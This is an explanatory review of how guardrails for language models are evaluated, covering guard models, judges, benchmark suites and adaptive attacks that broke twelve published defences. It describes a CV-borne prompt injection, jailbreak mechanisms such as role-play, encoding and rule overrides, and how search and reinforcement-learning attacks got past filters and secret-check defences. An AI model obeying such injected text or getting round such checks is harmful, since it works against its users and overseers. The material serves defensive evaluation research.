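# How guardrails for language models are evaluated against attacks and alternatives

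## What guardrails are and what an evaluation measures

Guardrails are controls that developers place around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to block or change harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Some scan the user's message, some check the model's answer, and some restrict which other software the model can operate. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around that training. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice at the AI companies that belong to this industry body, developers typically combine several kinds of protection because they do not trust any single one.

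An evaluation measures how often attackers get past these controls, how often the controls block people who mean no harm, and what the controls cost to run. Each of these is hard to measure precisely.

### One request through a guarded system

A company's recruiters might use an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads and scores CVs and can email candidates. A recruiter attaches a CV and asks the assistant to score it and invite the candidate if the score is high enough.

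The message first reaches an input filter. This can be a list of forbidden patterns, a small classifier, or a second language model instructed to label text as safe or unsafe. A separate classifier that does this labelling is called a guard model. If the filter blocks the message, the recruiter gets a stock refusal and the main model, called the target model, never runs. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, found that most filters at this stage added negligible delay. The same guard model took longer when it checked answers, because it had to wait for the target model to finish.

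If the message passes, the system combines it with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to discuss only recruitment. The target model receives these instructions in the same stream of text as the recruiter's message and the CV, so other text in that stream can counteract them.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They show it examples of declined requests and reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer, until it refuses many harmful requests on its own. These refusals come from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so strictly speaking they are not a guardrail, but any test of the whole system measures them too.

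While a model generates its answer, a probe can check the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. But only someone with access to the model's internals can install one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers also generally have to retrain the probe for each new model version.

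An output filter checks the answer, either once it is complete or piece by piece as the text appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that joins a probe and a filter in a cascade. The probe screens every exchange and passes only those it flags to a more compute-intensive check, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. Because a flag triggers this second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe.

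The last control limits tool calls. When the assistant tries to send the invitation, ordinary software either sends or blocks the email. The company might require a recruiter to approve it first, or allow email only to addresses already in its applicant database. These rules apply regardless of what text the model produces.

To get a harmful answer out of such a system, an attacker has to get past both the guardrail and the model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues report two figures: the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, and the share that end in a harmful answer. When Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, screened prompts for the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it let through 70.4% of attacks on average over nine kinds of attack, but only 22.7% ended in a harmful answer. Without Llama Guard the figure was 23.7%, so nearly all the protection came from the model's own refusals.

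### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The recruiter and the candidate could each attack this assistant. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does something its developer forbids. The recruiter might, for example, get it to explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter plays no part in this attack and may never see the line.

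Terminology varies. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "indirect prompt injection" only for planted instructions, and "direct prompt injection" for instructions the user types that are meant to override the developer's. It classes jailbreaks as direct attacks.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He advises developers to concentrate on fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do, and warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. A tester can often tell whether an injection worked by checking, for example, whether an email was sent or a file deleted, but a jailbreak usually produces only an answer, and someone has to decide how harmful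 it is.

### Who is attacking, and with what

Security researchers call a description of the attacker a threat model. It covers at least the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget.

NIST sorts attackers' goals into four groups: disrupting the service, making the system work against its purpose, extracting private information, and enabling misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer. With scores only, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs and can tell whether a failed attempt came close. With outputs only, the attacker sees just the final text, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Prompt injection also requires control over some document or web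 page that the model will read.

Evaluations differ most in the knowledge and resources they assume an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues follow a long-standing rule in security and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defence should not count as secure just because breaking it takes a cluster of graphics processors 24 hours. This demanding standard suits the question of whether a defence can be broken at all, but a company worried about casual misuse may reasonably care more about how much effort breaking it takes. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, to err on the side of caution.

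### Attack success, false positives and cost

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, but the unit counted varies. Wang and colleagues count attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that jailbreak studies count goals instead. A tester takes a set of harmful requests, tries each one once or many times, and uses a rule to decide whether the request as a whole succeeded. Under the most lenient rule, a request counts as successful if one try in hundreds works. They argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity, which requires the same definition of success, the same population of harmful goals, the same conditions for the attacker and the same rule for combining attempts.

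An evaluation also needs a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether each answer counts as a success. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Judges make errors, which can raise or lower the measured success rate.

Attack success rate alone is not enough to judge a guardrail, because a filter that blocks every message has a rate of zero but leaves the recruiter with an assistant that never answers. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a guardrail wrongly blocks, is 100% for that filter. That rate is also insufficient alone, since a filter that blocks nothing has no false positives. For this reason, *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, excludes from one of its comparisons any setting at which a detector catches fewer than half of the attacks.

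Real products fall between these extremes, and their results can differ widely. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares guardrails on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. A small version of Llama Guard caught 98.6% of the harmful queries and wrongly blocked 7.4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 46.0% of the harmful queries but wrongly blocked just 0.2% of the harmless ones. Which is better depends on how much harm would come from missing a dangerous query and from blocking a clinician's legitimate question.

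Evaluations also measure how much delay and processing a guardrail adds. Evaluators calculate the added delay, or latency, by timing the system with and without the guardrail and taking the difference. In *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a dedicated moderation service took about a quarter of a second per check, while GPT-4o in the same role took nearly a second. The extra processing can determine whether a guardrail is used at all. Anthropic's earlier classifier system increased computation by 23%, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, this increase and the system's refusal rate made it less practical to deploy.

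### Rare attacks and false alarms

Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is low depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The filter also blocks 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, or 999. In total, it blocks 1,094 requests, of which 95 are harmful.

| False-positive rate | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
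|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 50 | about 145 | about 66% |

In general, if b is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f the false-positive rate, then precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is bt / (bt + (1 − b)f). When b is this small, precision depends mostly on f. Even if a filter caught all 100 harmful requests, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean that only 9% of its blocks were correct.

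Real systems can reach the lower rate in the table. Cunningham and colleagues ran their cascade silently on Anthropic's production traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. These figures include correct flags, so the share of traffic flagged wrongly can only be lower.

Many detectors have much lower precision when attacks are rare. Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are real attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. This common measure is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, and it does not change with the share of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, the same detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.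 In *PIDS-Bench*, one detector's precision fell from 0.893 to 0.070 when the share of attacks fell from 10% to 0.1%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting the share of attacks that a detector catches when its threshold allows 1% false positives. This is more informative than AUROC, but the table shows that a 1% false positive rate is still too high if only one request in a thousand is harmful and every flag leads to a refusal. The acceptable rate also depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the same calculation for defences against faked voices and video, and notes that more false alarms may be justified when a flag triggers a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

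### Repeated attempts and zero breaks

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a guardrail stops 98% of individual attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts therefore has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how badly this can distort comparisons. One published study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but it sampled 392 answers per request for its own method, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, and only one for the rival. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%. The researchers also put plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at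 a setting that makes the model's output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real attempts do not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some targets are much harder than others, and extra attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. A single-attempt rate therefore predicts a persistent attacker's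 success poorly, and evaluators do better to measure success at several attempt counts.

A guardrail that never breaks in a test may still have a nonzero break rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no break in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So 300 trials without a break give an upper bound of about 1% on the true rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. When a test has no breaks, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 1% break rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one break.

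The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. That bound applies only to attacks of the kind tested. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, makes this point about a case with 6,000 failed attempts, for which the same calculation would give a bound of 0.05%. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

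### The parts of a full evaluation

A full evaluation has seven parts, and each guards against a way in which the others can mislead.

- A stated threat model. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin with a written requirement, for example that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model, and to say which attackers they have in mind.
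- Standard attacks, from a fixed collection that other researchers can run unchanged on other systems.
- Adaptive attacks, which people or programs develop against the particular defence. NIST cautions that current tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do.
- Harmless traffic, both ordinary requests and harmless ones that resemble attacks. The mix needs stating: for the detector with 12.2 false alerts per true one, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* gives a precision of 0.117 when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 0.039 when all were difficult.
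- Alternatives under equal conditions, including simple ones such as a better system prompt. Before Cunningham and colleagues compared two of their classifier designs, they set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, so that neither could look safer just by refusing more.
- Ablation, which means changing or removing one component while the rest stays fixed. VentureBeat reports a simple case from Anthropic's tests of its model Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, where an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without the added safeguards and on 2.09% with them.
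- Cost in delay and computing, measured at the same threshold as the attack results. Otherwise a developer could report the security of a strict setting alongside the speed and convenience of a loose one.

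## Standard attack suites and a test of ten guard models

Standard attacks come in fixed collections called suites. The builders of a suite start with harmful goals, usually plain requests spread over categories such as violent crime, weapons and fraud. They apply every attack method to every goal, so 100 goals and ten methods give 1,000 attack prompts. One method might wrap the request in a role-play, and another might encode it. The builders also add harmless requests, ideally on the same topics, and choose a judge to grade the answers. A suite for guard models doesn't need a judge, because these models output labels that the tester can compare with the correct ones.

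Two suites from 2024 standardized these parts so that papers could share them. *HarmBench*, by Mazeika and colleagues, gave researchers a common way to compare automated attacks and models' refusals, using a classifier trained for the task as the judge. Chao and colleagues built *JailbreakBench* because the field had no standard practice, papers calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways, and many withheld their prompts or code. They published 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones, a set of threat models, and the attack prompts.

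Later papers reuse both suites so that their results can be compared with earlier ones. HarmBench also still separated models that scored about the same on easier tests. It is one of five tests in HELM Safety, a collection from Stanford. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HarmBench scores from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, while no model scored below 0.92 on any of the other four tests. Sharing a setup also makes attacks easier to check. *Jailbreak Foundry*, a 2026 project, rebuilt 30 published attacks as software, ran them all under one setup, and usually got success rates close to the original ones.

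### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that grew out of a project to benchmark computing speed, has built a newer suite in stages. For version 0.5, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, took 1,200 plain requests in 12 hazard categories from MLCommons' existing safety test, AILuminate. They put the requests to 39 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Then they rewrote the requests with known jailbreak methods and put them to the same models again. The same judge graded both rounds, and the difference between the rounds is the resilience gap:

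resilience gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and every model did worse. Comparing the same requests with and without an attack is useful because an attack success rate of 40% is little evidence that the attack works if the model already gives harmful answers to 40% of plain requests.

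The gap still depends on which attacks the builders choose. In version 0.5, two methods were very effective and the weakest had almost no effect. Each method counted equally, so adding more weak methods would have made every model look more resilient.

For version 0.7, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how the prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the harm it seeks. Its taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, with rules that place each attack under exactly one mechanism. It covers attempts to override the model's rules, rewordings that keep the meaning, encodings and unusual formats, and combinations of instructions within one message. It excludes attacks spread over several messages, attacks in other languages, and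 prompt injection through documents or tools. A tester who uses it can state which mechanisms a suite covers and check whether a better score comes from a more resistant model or an easier mix of attacks.

Version 0.7 came without scores, and MLCommons stated that it was not a benchmark release. The main obstacle was the judge, whose reliability Maple and colleagues had not measured separately for each kind of attack. They therefore could not tell a model's weakness to an attack from the judge's errors on that kind of attack.

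MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in early 2026, according to *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, but it appeared in October. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They applied twelve attacks but left one out of the results because of a limitation in the judge. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The gap was larger in version 0.5, but they caution that this does not show that models have become safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

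How they chose the requests also affects the numbers. They ran about 12,000 prompts past 12 models, kept those that at least two models answered unsafely, and favoured those that most models handled safely. This suits a test of what attacks add, since an attack can only make a difference where a model would otherwise have answered safely, but it means that the 11.08% does not estimate how models treat harmful requests in general. The baseline also rests on few unsafe answers. For violent crimes it was 1.56%, or three unsafe answers out of 192, compared with 16.67% under attack.

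Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, they may have recognised the disguise and refused, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. The results don't show which explanation is correct. If a model refuses whatever looks like a jailbreak, it may also refuse harmless requests in the same format. A suite could check this by also applying its attack methods to harmless requests. Maple and colleagues say they may test such refusals in future.

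Version 1.0 includes attacks from all eight categories but not from all seventeen mechanisms, and it reports the judge's errors only as overall rates. The team noticed only after the test that one of the tested models had helped generate an attack. For version 1.1, the team plans a new judge and a larger set of human-labelled answers.

### How a judge changes the score

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. If q is the share of answers that are truly harmful, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags, then

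reported success rate = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

Goel and colleagues measured m and f for five candidate judges on 921 labelled items. The last column below shows the formula's result if 20% of answers are truly harmful.

| Candidate judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Reported success rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
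| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

So the same answers could produce a success rate of 4% or 78%, depending on the candidate used. Candidate 4 comes closest to the true rate, but only because the harmful answers it misses nearly offset the harmless ones it flags, and almost half of its flags would be wrong. Goel and colleagues chose candidate 1 because they thought missing a harmful answer was worse than flagging a harmless one. That priority is reasonable, but it inflates the success rate when most answers are harmless.

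Judge errors distort the results of a paired test even when the same judge scores both rounds. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). For candidate 1 this factor is 0.53, so a true fall of 20 points would be measured as about 11. The error rates probably change between rounds, however, because jailbreaks often produce answers in odd formats that are harder to judge.

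Maple and colleagues tested the version 1.0 judge on 859 answers, where it missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones. Those answers came from a larger group of models and a different set of requests than the benchmark's, and the error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark. With those rates, the judge would call at least 37.9% of answers unsafe even if every answer were harmless, yet it called only 18.65% unsafe under attack. Its error rates in the benchmark are therefore unknown, and the published ones cannot be used to correct the 7.57-point gap. The team advises against treating the absolute rates as precise.

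Other recent measurements also find large errors, though not always in the same direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, checks an automated judge against human labels on 600 answers. The judge flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. It missed 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a model equally easy to jailbreak in both fields would look safer in biology.

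*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human majority votes on 596 answers from HarmBench. A dedicated classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its flags were correct, so it counted about 17% more successful attacks than people did. Three general chat models used as judges found 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Harmless framing around a harmful text changed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. Much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start, which models sometimes write before helping anyway. The classifier resisted these tricks, but an attacker with access to its weights reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

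Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two older Anthropic models, Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Some disagreements between judges reflect different definitions of success rather than mistakes. Under the MLCommons standard, an answer to most kinds of request counts as unsafe if it either gives usable help or treats the harm as acceptable. A judge that looks only for useful instructions would report a lower attack success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes in its yes-or-no comparison, which raises the rate. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found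 that the scoring systems lacked criteria specific to each case. Without such criteria, each judge has to decide what a harmful answer to a particular request would contain.

### Ten guard models and 1,445 prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models directly, which avoided the problem of judging answers. Each model had to label 1,445 prompts in 21 categories, of which 935 were harmful and 510 were harmless. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy, 85.3%. It caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and allowed 91.2% of the harmless ones. A community version of Llama Guard came last with 38.0%, because it let nearly everything through.

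Young then divided the prompts into 1,300 published ones and 145 new ones written for the study. The published prompts came from JailbreakBench, two public collections of jailbreaks, and a public set of ordinary conversations. Qwen3Guard scored 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Young's breakdown covers nine of the ten guard models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts.

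Part of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. The published group contained 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new group contained 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard model that allowed everything would score 38% on the published group and 7% on the new one, a drop of 32 points with no change in its behaviour.

A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Young does not report those results for each group, but his totals limit them to narrow ranges. For example, Qwen3Guard labelled 49 new prompts correctly. At most 10 of those were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. The last two columns below come from the same calculation for each guard model.

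| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
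| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three most accurate guard models still do much worse on new harmful prompts. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so the mix of prompts can account for its entire reported drop of 26 points.

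Young argues that evaluators should care most about how well a guard model generalises, and says Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalises best because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But the table shows that this model caught about half of the harmful prompts in each group and failed to allow a third of the harmless ones. A small drop alone is not enough to show that a guard works well, since tossing a coin would give about 50% accuracy in both groups and therefore no drop.

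### Why the guard models did worse on new prompts

Chance does not explain the largest drops. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for accuracy on the 145 new prompts, far less than Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop but more than Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point drop. Several categories of new prompts contain only 10 examples, so the results for those categories are rough. The margin also depends on the prompts being a random sample of attacks, but Young acknowledges that they may lean towards styles he expected to work.

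The instructions that accompany each prompt do not explain Qwen3Guard's drop either. Young tried seven versions of them, and Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point. The new prompts are a tenth of the total, so even if they accounted for that whole point, accuracy on them would have changed by only about ten points. Other guard models were more sensitive to the instructions. ShieldGemma-2B's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. This weakens Young's finding that it outperforms the larger ShieldGemma-9B, because its lead in the main test was under eight points.

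Young favors the explanation that developers trained their guard models on the published prompts or on very similar ones. Such contamination is plausible because anyone can download the prompts, but he says he cannot prove it. Publication alone does not make a prompt easy to catch. Across all the guard models, the error rates were 56.9% and 54.8% on the two public jailbreak collections, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% on the harmful JailbreakBench requests, depending on the category.

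The new prompts may simply have been harder. JailbreakBench's requests state the harm openly, while many of the new ones present it as business or research. The guard models misclassified 96.8% of the business prompts and 76.6% of the research prompts. These prompts differed from the published ones in both novelty and style, so the results do not show which mattered. An experiment could separate the two effects by testing new requests in JailbreakBench's plain style and published requests rewritten as business questions. If guard models caught the new plain requests as often as the old ones, contamination would be a poor explanation. The study included ten new direct requests for harm, but that is too few to settle the question.

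The two groups may also follow different standards of what counts as harmful. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), so they shared a standard, but a guard model's developer may have chosen another. One example Young prints asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Many developers would want a guard model to allow that question.

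Some errors were missing labels rather than wrong judgements about harm. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The other 38% or so had neither result, apparently because the software could not read a label in the output. The model answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 11.1% of its responses, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. In a real product, the effect of a missing label depends on whether the surrounding software blocks the request or lets it through.

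The study's results therefore rule out chance and the mix of prompts as full explanations for the largest drops. Contamination, harder prompts and different standards may all have contributed, but the results can't separate their effects.

### Nineteen guard models under different policies

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X, takes its standards from written policies. The team collected more than 150 policies in eight domains, including finance, law, social media and computer code, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that break each rule, and the team produced harmless counterparts on the same topics. They scored 19 guard models mainly by F1, which combines the share of unsafe examples caught with the share of flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 100.

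The same guard model could do well in one domain and fail in another. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on rules from the EU's AI Act. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B scored 90.4 on finance and 63.8 on code. Newer versions were not always better. From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4, the score rose from 49.7 to 62.1 on messaging platforms but fell from 64.4 to 6.0 on rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

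A filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. No guard model reached that baseline on code, where the best score was 64.0. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the unsafe legal examples, but its F1 of 62.2 implies that only about 49% of its flags were correct, which is about what flagging at random would achieve.

A guard model can also score low because its developer never intended it to enforce the rule. A filter for violence and weapons, for example, is unlikely to flag a discriminatory hiring policy. Kang and colleagues therefore measure how well each guard model fits a particular set of policies, and a company choosing a guard model should first check which of those policies match its own.

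### What a fixed suite can establish

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, once someone has confirmed that the answer is harmful. Testers can also use a suite to check whether an update made a system better or worse, provided that the prompts, settings and judge stay the same. They can use MLCommons' paired design to test a guardrail's effect too, by running the same model with and without the guardrail.

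The absolute score is much less informative. It is an average over the attacks and harmless requests the builders chose, so it does not estimate the share of real attacks that a system would stop. It can also rise because developers have trained on the published prompts. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret partly for this reason, although its version 1.0 requests came from a public set.

Most suites also send each prompt once, with no follow-up. Cisco, which sells AI security products, argues in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) that single-message tests such as HarmBench and AILuminate understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. A real attacker can read a refusal and change the next prompt, so a good score on a fixed suite does not show that a defence would survive adaptive attacks.

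## Twelve defences retested by attackers who adapt

Researchers who defend image classifiers learned years ago that good results against fixed attacks can be misleading. Changing a photo's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers proposed many defences against this, and others repeatedly broke them by designing attacks for the specific defence.

### The precedent from image classifiers

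Attackers usually find these changes with the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. They change the image a little in the most damaging direction, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their developers had argued could withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences made the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless. Small changes to an image could still fool the classifier, but the usual attacks, which rely on the gradient, no longer found them. Some defences cleaned up each image with a step that had no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image closely resembled the original, the team could run this step normally but ignore it when calculating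 the gradient, and the approximation was good enough. With this and two other techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the team still broke all thirteen defences they examined, even though almost all the developers had run adaptive attacks themselves. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than the developers' own and needed only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

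### Twelve defences in four families

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported that developers of defences were repeating these mistakes. Most developers either tested against a fixed set of prompts or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. The team chose twelve published defences and attacked each with methods tailored to it.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO adds a passage automatically optimised to prevent known jailbreaks.

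Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks, and the other two defend against prompt injections.

Four of the defences are filters: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor's design is proprietary.

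Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on a secret check. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, planted text probably caused the call, since the user's request was absent from the second run.

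### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, tries them on the defended system and scores the results. The most promising candidates then guide the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose which words to replace. They are unreliable on text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and the team used them only against RPO.
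- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model. The model had five tries in each session, with a score after each, and 32 sessions per case. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely. The attacking model also received the methodology section of the paper that described the defence.
- Search leaves the attacking model's weights alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, a second model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept a varied pool of the best. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
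- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again.

The score matters because an attacker who sees only that attempts failed can't tell what to change. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, describes an attempt at an adaptive test in which the score stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the attacking program had nothing to learn from. The paper therefore claims robustness only against static attacks, and notes that a failed attack run is not evidence that a defence is robust.

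### Static and adaptive results

Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while search attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning attacks beat RPO in 98% of cases, and the gradient attack beat it in 96%. Among the trained models, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded every time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model, search attacks got past three of the filters in 90% to 94% of scenarios and past PIGuard in 71%. An attack on Data Sentinel made the target model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no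 defence.

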